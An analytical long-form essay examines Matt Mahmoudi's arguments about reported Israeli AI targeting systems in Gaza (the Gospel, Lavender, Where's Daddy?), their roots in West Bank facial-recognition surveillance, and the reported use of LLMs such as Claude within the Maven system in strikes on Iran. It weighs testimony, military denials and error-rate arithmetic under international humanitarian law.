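# Matt Mahmoudi on automated violence and AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

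## The AI targeting systems reported in Gaza, 2023 to 2024

Matt Mahmoudi works on artificial intelligence and human rights at Amnesty International, as a researcher and adviser, and teaches digital humanities at the University of Cambridge as an assistant professor. According to a biography at the online law and policy journal Just Security, they have also lectured in sociology at Cambridge and served as interim head of Amnesty's Silicon Valley Initiative. Mahmoudi was the lead author of *Automated Apartheid*, Amnesty's report on Israel's use of facial recognition on Palestinians, wrote the book *Migrants in the Digital Periphery* (2025) and co-edited *Resisting Borders & Technologies of Violence* (2024). Since October 2023 they have argued that the AI targeting systems reported in Gaza speed up killing and provide an excuse for it, and that the systems grew out of the surveillance of Palestinians.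 Much of that argument depends on fairly little reporting on three Israeli military systems: the Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy?

The war began on October 7, 2023, when militants led by Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, attacked southern Israel, killing around 1,200 people and abducting about 240. Israel responded with an air campaign and then a ground invasion. By February 2026 Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites that count alongside reports that Israeli military officials had accepted a toll of around 70,000. Amnesty has called the campaign a genocide and Israel's rule over Palestinians apartheid. Israel rejects both findings.

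### Decision support and the law of targeting

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends a target or an action, leaving the formal decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Every published account, even the most hostile, describes the Gaza systems as decision support, with a person approving each strike beforehand. Meyer (2024) pointed out in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* that public warnings about AI in war had mostly concerned autonomous weapons. The reports from Gaza therefore opened a somewhat different argument, about how meaningful the human approval is.

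The kill chain is the military term for the steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. Before the strike, someone has to confirm what the target is, locate it, estimate who else is nearby, choose a weapon and give approval. The Gospel and Lavender propose targets at the start of the chain. The army uses Where's Daddy? later, when it already has a person's name and wants to know where and when to strike.

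International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs all of these steps. Under the duty of distinction, attackers may target only fighters and military objectives, and when in doubt they must presume that a person is a civilian. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The duty of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, including in their choice of weapon. The proportionality test applies to what a commander could know before the strike, so the quality of the data and the time people spend examining it matter a great deal legally.

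### The Gospel

The first detailed account was *‘A mass assassination factory’*, which +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published in November 2023. The investigation drew on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence services. Much of it concerned the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), a system that recommends buildings and other structures as targets.

The input is intelligence data, which one source thought was too much for tens of thousands of officers to process. The output is a list of recommended sites, including the private homes of people whom the army suspects of belonging to Hamas or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. An officer then looks over each recommendation, though a former officer said this need not take long. Each target file also includes an estimate of how many civilians the strike will kill, and commanders set a limit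 on that number. Under a directive known as "Collateral Damage 5", officers could strike any target with an estimate of five civilian deaths or fewer.

The army has been open about how fast it produces targets. Its spokesperson said on November 2, 2023 that the Gospel allowed it to do so "at a fast pace". Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had already told the news site Ynet that the army's targets division generated 100 new targets a day during the May 2021 war, up from 50 a year in the past. He called the division a "machine", though it included hundreds of officers and soldiers. By November 10, 2023, the army had reported attacking 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day, compared with at most 122 a day in the 51-day war of 2014. The military also claimed that the Gospel reduced civilian casualties, but critics in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023)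 doubted this.

### Lavender and Where's Daddy?

Lavender scores people. The journalist Yuval Abraham disclosed its existence in April 2024, again for +972 Magazine and Local Call. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. The best-known figures about Lavender come from these officers.

In earlier wars, the Israeli army had bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after an officer had cross-checked the evidence against each one. After October 7, it allowed the bombing of any member of Hamas's military wing at home, whatever their rank. Israeli intelligence had no list of the junior members because it had not routinely tracked them, and according to Abraham's sources, Lavender produced one.

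The army trained the software on data about known militants. The software learned their characteristic features, then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for the same features and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. The sources did not list the features, but a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a very similar "target machine" and gives examples such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and moving house often. These are proxy data, or indirect signs used in place of direct evidence that someone is a fighter. Many civilians also change phones and addresses in a war that displaces most of the population.

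Officers chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that the list reached 37,000 people at its peak and that its length depended on where the army set the threshold. On days when targets ran short, the army lowered it. At times the list then filled with police officers and civil defence workers.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and judged 90 per cent of them correct. Because of that result, the sources said, the army approved the lists wholesale and stopped requiring officers to look at the underlying intelligence. Officers then only had to check that the target was male, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. B. spent about 20 seconds on each name and checked dozens a day. At 20 seconds each, one officer could clear all 37,000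 names in roughly 206 hours. Critics say such a check lacks meaningful human control, meaning a person's real ability, with enough time and information, to judge and refuse a strike.

Next, officers loaded names into Where's Daddy?, which tracked the people and sent an alert when one of them entered the family home. An officer could then mark the house for bombing. One source recalled adding about 1,200 names without asking anyone, because the number of attacks had dropped. Three sources said the army used unguided bombs on junior targets to save expensive ones. These bombs usually brought down the whole house.

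The army's limit on how many civilians a strike could kill depended on the target's rank. For a junior militant, one source gave a limit of 20 and another gave 15; B. remembered 15 in the first week, then five, then a higher number again. For senior commanders, the army several times accepted more than 100 civilian deaths, and one source put the number at about 300 for the strike on the brigade commander Ayman Nofal on October 17, 2023. For comparison, Abraham cites Peter Gersten, an American general in the campaign against Islamic State, who said the limit for a low-level commander there was typically zero. Officers did not verify in real time that the target was still at home, so some strikes killed a family and missed the target.

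### What the error rate can bear

If the 10 per cent error rate found in the sample held for the whole list of 37,000, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Sampling error alone makes that figure uncertain. If the sample contained 300 names, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 6.6 to 13.4 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The changing threshold is a bigger problem. Lowering the threshold adds people with weaker scores, who are probably misidentified more often, so an error rate measured at one threshold is a poor guide to a list drawn up at another.

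The 90 per cent accuracy rate also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. Abraham describes it as accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", and Hamas ran a government as well as an army. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom this source did not regard as militants. If the checkers counted a policeman as a correct identification, the true rate of unlawful targets was higher than 10 per cent. The figure of 3,700 is not a death toll. Nobody has published how many people on the list the army struck, and the figure leaves out the relatives and neighbours of those Lavender marked correctly.

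The officers' accounts do not fully agree either. E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and that the army stopped mainly to save bombs. Others said the army began approving Lavender's lists wholesale about two weeks into the war and fully expanded home tracking some weeks after that. If E. is right, Lavender may have had little part in the bombing of junior militants' homes. Officers in different rooms could easily remember different phases, but anyone who wants to attribute a share of the deaths to Lavender would first need to reconcile these dates.

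### The Israeli military's answer

The Israel Defense Forces deny most of this. In a response to the Guardian, which had received Abraham's material in advance, the IDF described the "system" as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied that it contained a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. The IDF said it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether a person is one. It said its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and that commanders judge the proportionality of each strike on the information available beforehand. It also rejected "outright" any claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes, and blamed Hamas for placing fighters and weapons among civilians, a practice Abraham's own sources partly confirmed.

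Most of this describes rules and leaves open how long analysts took in October 2023. It also makes membership of an armed group, "like the Hamas' military wing", the test for a lawful target, which is narrower than the affiliation that the sample check reportedly measured. The flat denial of prediction is hard to believe. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a tool that learned from known militants and ranked other people by their resemblance to them, and said that the army had used it in Gaza in 2021. Such a ranking is a prediction, even if the army keeps the results in a database. However, the officer insisted that people of "flesh and blood" make the decisions.

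In *Expedient or Reckless?*, published in April 2024, the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott thought that the military and the officers could both be telling the truth. He proposed that the military was describing what the tools were for and how the process should run, while the officers were describing what happened under pressure. The evidence for haste came from the military's own announcements, which reported 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott guessed that about ten military lawyers were on duty at a time, and he found careful review at that pace implausible.

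The arithmetic is weaker than it looks, because ten lawyers sharing 36 targets an hour have nearly 17 minutes for each. That is hurried but far longer than 20 seconds, and the army had surely prepared some of those targets before the war. In a reply beneath the article, Cox, an academic and former military lawyer, objected that a lawyer need not review every target file and that Elliott had trusted unnamed sources too readily. Elliott answered that Israel had no troops inside Gaza on October 8, and that few of the targets could therefore have been urgent enough to justify shortcuts. That is a fair reply on urgency, but it doesn't address the objection about unnamed sources.

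### What outside evidence adds

In September 2024 Human Rights Watch published an assessment of four tools: the three above and a system that monitored evacuation through mobile phone data. In May 2024 its researchers had found operational data in the source code of the Israeli military's evacuation website, apparently posted by mistake, with population figures and attack counts for 620 blocks of Gaza. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool that does what Where's Daddy? reportedly does, but confirmed no further technical details. It inferred from the Unit 8200 officer's presentation that Lavender, or a closely related system, uses "positive unlabeled learning", in which a model trains on a set of known cases and a much larger group of people about whom nothing has been established. The model then identifies more people like the known cases, though few of its suggestions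 come with any confirmation.

Human Rights Watch concluded that the tools rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, and that using them risks violating the duties of distinction and precaution. Phone location data, for instance, is too imprecise to prove that a particular person is in a particular house. But Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used the tools, or what other intelligence its officers consulted alongside them. An analysis discussed in Kurz's (2026) interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, goes further, finding that Lavender violates humanitarian law.

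In September 2026, Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, presented their documentary of the same name, which is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. The website NAZA Documentary counts 24 Israeli intelligence officers in the film, compared with six in the Lavender interviews, and *What the film NAZA reveals about Israel’s bombing of Gaza* (Overton, 2026) lists AI targeting among the subjects of their testimony. The film is not an independent check on the Lavender interviews, because Abraham gathered those too and some of the officers may be the same people.

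The film has drawn heavy criticism. Israel condemned it when almost nobody had seen it, as Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* observed, so that condemnation carries little weight as evidence. O'Donoghue (2026), in *The Real “NAZA”*, accuses the directors of selectively editing remarks by Israel's president, which, if true, reflects badly on them but is not evidence about how Lavender works. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, raises the more relevant objection that the witnesses may lack first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. An officer at a targeting desk can testify to a 20-second check but may not know why a commander set the limit at 15 civilians.

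Ben Daniel cites an account in the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth that comes from outside this group of witnesses and supports what the officers said about the pressure to produce more targets. According to the account, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, told a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war that the army had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why not 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. The account does not show which software met the demand.

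Human Rights Watch has confirmed the basic function of Where's Daddy?, and the military's own statements confirm the Gospel's existence and speed. The military also admits to having a database that broadly matches Lavender. The only sources for the 37,000 names, the 10 per cent, the 20 seconds and the limits of 15 or 20 civilians are still unnamed officers. Nobody outside the military knows what threshold applied on a given day, how many strikes began with a software recommendation, or how many of the dead Lavender had marked by mistake. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published in mid-2024 by the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that the evidence suggested the IDF had put speed ahead of accuracy, but that no one could fully test the claims unless the IDF opened its systems to inspection.

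## From surveillance of Palestinians to targeting in Gaza, 2023 to 2025

Mahmoudi was studying Israel's surveillance of Palestinians before the war in Gaza began, and they see the targeting systems as an outgrowth of that surveillance. On their account, the army gathered data on a whole population in the West Bank, used software to sort people into categories, and got soldiers used to acting on the result. The evidence for this is mostly good, but Mahmoudi links it to the targeting in Gaza in several ways, some much better supported than others.

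### The Wolf systems and Mabat 2000

Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) came out five months before the war. It covers Hebron, in the occupied West Bank, and East Jerusalem. In Hebron it focuses on H2, the sector under full Israeli military control, where about 33,000 Palestinians and about 800 Israeli settlers live.

Wolf Pack, the oldest of the Hebron systems, is a military database meant to hold a profile of every Palestinian in the West Bank. A profile includes the person's photograph, address, relatives, permits and number plate, and whether the Israeli authorities want to arrest them. The Jerusalem Post reports that profiles also include a security rating. At first, a soldier who stopped someone had to phone an operations room and wait, sometimes for a very long time, while an operator looked the person up.

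Blue Wolf put those records on soldiers' phones. The Washington Post revealed the app in November 2021, in an article that Stars and Stripes (2021) reprinted. A soldier photographs a face, and if the app finds a match, it flashes red for arrest, yellow for detention or green for passage, according to WNYC Studios' *Israeli Military Surveillance Program Targets And Monitors Palestinians Using Facial Recognition Technology*. The app also collects new faces. Soldiers told Breaking the Silence, an organisation of Israeli army veterans that gathers testimony, that the app ranked units by the number of Palestinians they had photographed. High-scoring units photographed more than 1,000 a week, and commanders gave prizes to the winners.

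A sergeant who served in Hebron in 2020 told Breaking the Silence that patrols went out with the order "Collect ten faces". The sergeant had told the soldiers that this would make life easier for Palestinians at checkpoints, but later called such explanations lies and said the real purpose was "control". The sergeant also described one ordinary police use, checking a photograph before an arrest so that soldiers knew whom they were looking for, but that hardly explains why patrols had a quota of passers-by.

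At checkpoints, cameras photograph everyone who enters, and Red Wolf compares each face with stored images. If it finds no match, it adds the new face to the database without the person's consent. Soldiers can attach an identity number to the picture, and after enough visits the software recognises the person unaided. Only Palestinians have to use these checkpoints, because the settlers have other roads.

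Mabat 2000 belongs to the Israeli police and covers the Old City of Jerusalem. It began around 2000 as a camera network and gained facial recognition in 2017 and 2018. Amnesty's researchers walked through the area and estimated one or two cameras for every five metres.

For this research, Amnesty interviewed 21 people in May and June 2022, seven of them in Hebron. It also used soldiers' testimony from Breaking the Silence, including that of a commander and two officers who had served in early 2022. The team could not examine the software. In an interview published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a team member said they had learned of Red Wolf from residents, who reported that soldiers they had never met identified them before they showed any papers. Amnesty chose not to approach Israeli officials during the research. It wrote to the government for comment 13 days before publication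 and got no reply.

This method works well for finding out what happens to people at a checkpoint, but poorly for finding out how databases connect. In *Automated Apartheid*, a Democracy Now! interview from May 2023, when the report came out, Mahmoudi was careful to say only that there was "a high risk" of Red Wolf drawing on the faces soldiers had collected with Blue Wolf.

### Green, yellow and red

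A soldier who had operated Red Wolf explained the colours to Breaking the Silence. Green means the person can go through after a security check. Yellow means the system has not identified them, and the soldier has to phone the military's district office for instructions. Red means the army wants to arrest the person, so the soldier locks the turnstile and calls for someone to collect them.

Mahmoudi argues that soldiers defer to these colours. At a live recording of the podcast Computer Says Maybe in Mexico City in 2025, they said it made no difference if the soldier at the screen had watched a resident leave home every day: "You will be denied if the algorithm says no." They added that soldiers had testified to "system deference", letting the system judge because the soldiers did not want to.

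Residents' accounts in the Amnesty report give this some support. A man whom Amnesty calls Eyad said that soldiers sometimes told people on their way home that their names were not in the database, and then refused to let them through. Two activists recalled that residents used to rely on soldiers' lack of interest or occasional leniency, which is not possible with a camera.

The Red Wolf operator's testimony does not fit the argument well. When asked how often the light turned red, the soldier said that it "never happened", because wanted people used other routes. The soldier attributed yellow lights to "a computer bug" and had never really had a yellow light. Almost everyone came up green or had no ID, and soldiers turned back the people without ID. A soldier who sees green all day has little opportunity to defer to the system in refusing someone passage. This soldier also ran whatever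 security check seemed right and then pressed the button that opened the turnstile. Rooney (2025), in *Automated Apartheid*, a magazine article with the same title as Amnesty's report, is therefore wrong to say that Red Wolf takes human decisions out of the process altogether.

That is one soldier's experience, though Breaking the Silence gave Amnesty other testimonies, and Mahmoudi may have had those in mind. Even so, a checkpoint is an odd place to look for evidence about air strikes, because an intelligence officer with a list of names can't talk to the people on it the way a soldier at a turnstile can talk to the person in front of them. The officers who told Abraham that they spent 20 seconds on each name are much better evidence of deference in targeting, and their accounts don't depend on Hebron.

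### Facial recognition in Gaza

In March 2024 the New York Times reported that the army was using facial recognition in Gaza too. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF enhances wartime surveillance, deploys facial recognition in Gaza*, the programme involved Unit 8200 and combined Google Photos with software from Corsight, a private Israeli company. The army first used it to look for hostages and, after the ground invasion, increasingly to look for anyone with ties to Hamas or other armed groups. The Times also reported, according to the privacy association IAPP, that the technology sometimes wrongly flagged civilians as wanted militants.

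Three of the officials who spoke to the Times did so because they thought the programme was a misuse of time and resources. An army spokesperson would not discuss the programme, but said the military carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations" and tries to minimise harm to uninvolved people.

Mahmoudi responded that April in PetaPixel's *Israel’s Vast Facial Recognition Program in Gaza Exposed* (2024), saying that facial recognition could dehumanise Palestinians and worrying that soldiers were unlikely to question whether it worked. The reported false matches support the concern about accuracy, but they do not establish whether soldiers questioned the results. Some of the people involved had enough doubts about the programme to go to a newspaper.

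A year later, in Mexico City, Mahmoudi placed all of this in a much longer history. It began with the "village files" that British intelligence and Zionist groups compiled on Palestinian villages before Israel existed, and continued through the databases of the 1960s and 1970s to Wolf Pack and the facial recognition networks. Mahmoudi said that Israel now uses facial recognition, anomaly detection and predictive algorithms on Palestinians, and that "the same kinds of systems" connect to target selection in Gaza.

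They also credited the phrase "automated apartheid" to Keith Breckenridge, who has written about biometric records in apartheid South Africa. Mahmoudi recalled that IBM had described its work for that government as file management. The comparison is useful for Gaza, where the IDF has called the system that Abraham described "simply a database". A filing system can do great harm if its categories are used to decide who may travel or who becomes a target. The comparison is not evidence of which categories the Israeli army used.

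### The proxy-data objection

Mahmoudi's objection to proxy data is the strongest part of the argument, and it would hold even if the Wolf systems had never existed. Mahmoudi explained it most fully in April 2026, in Computer Says Maybe's *Computer Says Kill*. They said systems such as Lavender drew on people's calls and social media posts, and even on whether they had posted a photo of themselves near a Hamas-affiliated building. But Hamas governed Gaza and ran its public buildings, so nearly everyone spent time near one. In Mexico City, Mahmoudi had described the result as people becoming "relationally" Hamas just by being there.

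A sign is useful evidence only if it is much more common among fighters than among everyone else, and the rarer fighters are, the greater that difference must be. Suppose a hypothetical territory has 500,000 men, of whom 30,000 are fighters, and a system flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 5 per cent of the other men. It therefore flags 27,000 fighters and 23,500 non-fighters. Although the system is 18 times as likely to flag a fighter as a non-fighter, about 47 per cent of the people on its list are there by mistake, because non-fighters outnumber fighters by almost 16 to one.

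Mahmoudi criticises the use of regular presence near a Hamas-linked building as a proxy for being a fighter. If 95 per cent of the fighters and 80 per cent of the other men fit that description, flagging them all would produce a list of 28,500 fighters and 376,000 non-fighters. About 7 per cent of the list would be fighters, compared with 6 per cent of a list of men picked at random.

Combining several weak signs can produce strong evidence, but only if the signs are reasonably independent of one another. In wartime Gaza they often aren't. A family that loses its home in an air strike may move twice, borrow phones and join new WhatsApp groups as a result. Software that counts the moves, the phones and the groups as three separate grounds for suspicion is treating the effects of one air strike as independent evidence.

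However, the arithmetic is also a problem for Mahmoudi's argument. The army's sample check reportedly found that 90 per cent of Lavender's selections were correct. In the hypothetical territory, a system that flags 27,000 fighters could reach 90 per cent only if it flagged no more than 3,000 of the 470,000 non-fighters, or fewer than one in 150. A system relying on proximity to public buildings could never be that selective. So either Lavender had much better data than Mahmoudi suggests, or the checkers counted some non-fighters as correct selections, which is quite possible given the reported make-up of the training data. Without a list of Lavender's features, nobody outside the army can tell how much weight, if any, the software gave to a photograph beside a public building.

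In Mexico City, Mahmoudi went further and questioned the focus on civilians. They argued that Palestinians have a right under international law to resist occupation by force, so labelling someone a combatant should not end the discussion. But international humanitarian law allows attacks on fighters whether or not their cause is just. A right to resist might make the wider war unlawful or unjust, but it does not affect whether Lavender could distinguish fighters from police officers.

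### Shared data, technology and markets

Mahmoudi's claim that surveillance feeds targeting could mean that the two share data. In Gaza they apparently did, since Lavender reportedly used surveillance data on most of the population. There is no comparable evidence that the army used its Hebron databases for targeting in Gaza, and they seem unlikely to have helped, since Wolf Pack holds profiles of people in the West Bank. Amnesty International expressly left Gaza out of its research.

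The case on data grew stronger in August 2025, when the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call found that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store "millions" of intercepted Palestinian phone calls, as Rooney notes. Interception on that scale necessarily includes civilians, and a record of who calls whom is what software needs to score people by their contacts.

Microsoft had published the results of an internal audit a couple of weeks before the Mexico City event. Marwa Fatafta of the digital rights organisation Access Now, another panellist, told Computer Says Maybe that the company had found no harm to civilians in Gaza but admitted it could not see how the military used its products on the military's own systems. Microsoft investigated again after the August reports. In September 2025 it said it had found evidence for parts of the reporting, and it disabled some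 services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. These findings are good evidence that something was wrong with the arrangement, but they do not establish that the calls went into Lavender.

Mahmoudi could also mean that the technology is shared. The best evidence for this is that Unit 8200 took part in the facial recognition programme in Gaza, and the head of its AI centre has described a ranking tool much like Lavender. But these are different kinds of software. Facial recognition matches a face to a name, whereas Lavender reportedly scores people whose names the army already has. A legal analysis published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, treats false positives as a danger of both. The Gaza programme reportedly ran on Corsight and Google Photos, and none of the accounts of it mention Red Wolf or Blue Wolf.

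The transfers that Amnesty documented went from Gaza to the West Bank. Israel deployed Basel, a biometric system for controlling the passage of Palestinian workers, first in Gaza and later in the West Bank. The army says on its website that it brought parts of Hebron's "smart city" surveillance over from Gaza and adapted them. This fits Mahmoudi's broader view that Israel runs one apparatus of control across both territories, but not the idea that Hebron was a rehearsal for Lavender.

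The remaining link is commercial. Mahmoudi argues that companies test products on Palestinians and then sell them abroad as "combat proven", often for use on migrants and other people with few protections. In Mexico City, Mahmoudi gave two examples. The Israeli arms company Elbit made surveillance towers on the southern border of the United States, and Oosto, an Israeli company formerly called AnyVision, sells facial recognition to American police. Microsoft sold its stake in AnyVision while saying that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing. Mahmoudi takes the sale as a tacit admission, but a company may also sell an investment just because it has become embarrassing.

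Both examples concern surveillance products rather than systems for choosing targets. They show Israeli companies selling abroad, but not that use on Palestinians helped to make the sale. Mahmoudi would need something like a tender document or a buyer's testimony to show that, and neither example includes one. The trade that Amnesty traced in detail ran in the opposite direction. Amnesty identified cameras in East Jerusalem from Hikvision, a Chinese manufacturer, and TKH Security, a Dutch one, but could not identify the supplier of the facial recognition software. TKH replied that it had no direct business with Israeli security forces and had not dealt with its Israeli distributor since August 2019.

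## How Mahmoudi says AI speeds up killing and excuses it, 2025 to 2026

Mahmoudi argues that using AI for targeting gives an army an excuse for killing it already intended, and speeds up the killing by cutting out people who might have objected. Mahmoudi developed these two arguments about Gaza and in 2026 extended them to large language models (LLMs), the AI models behind chatbots. Both arguments have some good evidence behind them, but they conflict with each other more than Mahmoudi acknowledges.

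### AI as an alibi

In Mexico City in 2025, Mahmoudi told Computer Says Maybe that Israel was engaged in "AI washing of military targets". Mahmoudi argued that Israel had no legitimate targets in Gaza, so it used proxy data to tie people to Hamas and then pointed to the software's output. "The alibi is AI," they said. The claim that Israel had no legitimate targets goes too far, because Hamas fighters and rocket launchers are lawful targets under international humanitarian law. But the argument would still hold if the army wanted to strike many more people than it had grounds to strike.

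In an interview that Computer Says Maybe released on April 16, 2026, Mahmoudi said the systems' purpose was to "justify, normalize and provide an alibi for committing the crimes" that certain people already had in mind.

Wanda Muñoz, a consultant on AI and human rights who also spoke in Mexico City, thought that armies have a soldier press the button so that they can claim the system is not an autonomous weapon. The army can then say that an officer approved the strike, while the officer can blame the score.

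The best support for the alibi argument comes from Abraham's sources, who said the army lowered Lavender's threshold on days when targets ran short. By their account, the army adjusted its standard of proof to produce the number of targets it wanted, instead of letting the evidence determine that number. Marwa Fatafta of Access Now gave Computer Says Maybe another example in June 2026, citing the Guardian's finding that Israel had used intercepted phone calls to justify killings after the fact. Those calls served as an alibi in the ordinary sense, but they were recordings, not AI scores.

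The army's public statements fit the argument less well. The IDF denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives, but one would expect it to cite Lavender if the system were an excuse for the outside world. So if Lavender is an excuse, it serves mostly inside the army, where it lets officers approve names they might otherwise have questioned.

Mahmoudi's claim that the tools were designed to provide an excuse for killing is even weaker. The same testimony also fits Elliott's explanation that officers under pressure misused tools built for ordinary intelligence work. To show that the tools were designed for that purpose, Mahmoudi would need design documents or a developer's testimony, but cites neither.

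An excuse can work whether or not it is true, so if Lavender is an alibi, it is not obvious why Mahmoudi should also object that it runs on bad data. Mahmoudi said in April that the bad results are "by design". On that reading, both objections can hold, and the poor data is evidence of the motive, because an army that really wanted to find fighters would have looked for better signs. But an army in a hurry would also settle for poor data, so the data alone doesn't show whether Lavender is an alibi or a product of carelessness.

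The army's check of several hundred names is also inconclusive. It suggests that accuracy mattered to the army, but someone who wanted permission to stop checking would also welcome a good result. The army's conduct after its strikes is stronger evidence. According to the +972 Magazine reporting that RUSI cites, the army abolished damage assessments for strikes on junior militants. Without them, it had no routine way to find out whom it had killed or to correct the software. RUSI saw no sign that the army was trying to learn from its strikes, and thought the army either did not regard the civilian deaths as errors or did not care.

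In Mexico City, Mahmoudi invoked a right to armed resistance to argue that even a correct label of "combatant" should not settle the matter. Lawyers dispute that right. In 1982 the UN General Assembly affirmed the legitimacy of armed struggle against foreign occupation, but its resolutions do not bind states, and Israel and the United States voted against this one. Whether or not the right exists, the ban on attacking civilians applies to both sides and covers families in Gaza as well as the Israeli civilians whom militants killed on October 7.

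### Compressing the kill chain

Mahmoudi argues that AI speeds up killing by compressing the scrutiny of intelligence before a strike. Someone used to have to ask where the information came from, whether it was credible, and why it made this person a target. With AI tools, Mahmoudi told Computer Says Maybe in April, "that layer is now squashed". They credited the political theorist Elke Schwarz with the underlying idea, the "technification" of the kill chain. Questions of ethics and context that people would once have discussed with colleagues and a commander are reduced to whether a probability on a screen passes a threshold.

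Schwarz and Renic had made a related claim about Lavender and the Gospel. In a line that Elliott quotes, they wrote that "target expansion, not refinement, is the point and outcome of such systems."

Reviewing Lavender's 37,000 names would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, compared with 18,500 hours at 30 minutes each. Ten officers working 12 hours a day would finish the 20-second reviews in under two days and the 30-minute reviews in about five months.

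Thirty minutes is only an illustration, since the law sets no minimum. But the calculation is also a reason not to put too much of the blame on software. With 110 officers on the same shifts, the army could have spent half an hour on each name and finished in about two weeks. It had called up hundreds of thousands of reservists, so 110 officers would have been a small number. Software made a list of 37,000 names possible, but the army's decisions about staff and priorities led to the 20-second reviews.

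Compression can also mean merging two steps of the chain. The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who defend the army's procedures, describe a tool called Fire Factory that combines developing a target with choosing the means to strike it. Elliott called this a red flag, because intelligence staff should work out who is a target without pressure from the people planning the attack. Cox, the former military lawyer, replied that the two groups aren't separated in this way and that separating them would put civilians at greater risk. Cox is probably right that they need to work closely together, but they can do that without one piece of software doing both jobs. Combining the jobs in software could leave nobody in a position to send a weak case back.

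Cox argued on the other side but also supplied some of the best evidence for the value of slow human review. Cox had taken part in thousands of legal reviews of targets, very often noticed problems that someone without specialist experience would have missed, and several times averted a strike that would have killed civilians. This is what Mahmoudi means by human friction. Cox argued that armies can't always manage such review in a large war. That is true, but skipping the review doesn't remove the problems it would have found.

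### Why an operator would say yes

Mahmoudi also argues that people approve what the software recommends because approval is safer for them, regardless of what happens to the person on the list. An operator who approves has followed the procedure, while one who refuses has to say that the computer is wrong and may end up, as Mahmoudi put it, "in a room with some superior and their superior".

This differs from automation bias, which *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) defines as the tendency to trust and follow what a computer produces. Mahmoudi's operator may well doubt the computer's output and approve anyway. Training people to be sceptical might therefore reduce automation bias, but it would do little for an operator who is already sceptical and afraid of the consequences.

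The evidence can't yet separate the two. RUSI attributed the hurried reviews in Gaza to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue. Mahmoudi did not cite an operator who had suffered for refusing, and he said "I bet" when he suggested that some American personnel had come under pressure over Iran. Mimran says that lawyers and commanders in the Israeli army sometimes reject targets the software proposes. If so, people at that level can refuse, though a senior lawyer risks much less by refusing than a junior analyst with dozens of names to clear.

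In June 2026 Mahmoudi extended the point about responsibility by citing *On Violence* (1970), in which the political theorist Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by nobody", a system in which "there is nobody left with whom one can argue". Mahmoudi said AI does much the same, turning questions that ought to trouble a person into a checklist, and noted that the comparison went somewhat beyond their remit at Amnesty.

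Arendt's phrase "rule by nobody" describes very well how targeting looks to a Palestinian who wants to contest a score, or to an analyst who sees only one step of the process. But it is misleading about who is responsible, because people chose Lavender's threshold and set the limit on civilian deaths. Arendt herself argued that rule by nobody is still rule, so the phrase should not be used as another excuse.

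### Claude, Maven and the war on Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. The American military used the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Maven puts drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals and documents on one map, marks possible targets, and suggests which weapons could strike them. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before.

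CSIS also cites an assessment of a series of army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Mahmoudi describes this compression but did not mention its scale. Some of the additional staff in 2003 had only moved data between systems, but others could presumably have noticed a mistake.

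Claude, an LLM made by the American company Anthropic, runs inside this platform, but its exact role is still unclear. According to the Washington Post, as quoted in Reece (2026), two unnamed people said that Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. This does not specify which part of the system did what. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that helps the other components work together and does not itself recommend targets. CENTCOM is the US command for the Middle East. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) noted in early March that the Pentagon had not explained exactly how it was using the model.

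Claude may not have been the only LLM involved. According to Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026), a senior Pentagon official said in June that the military had also used Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI, in strikes on Iran.

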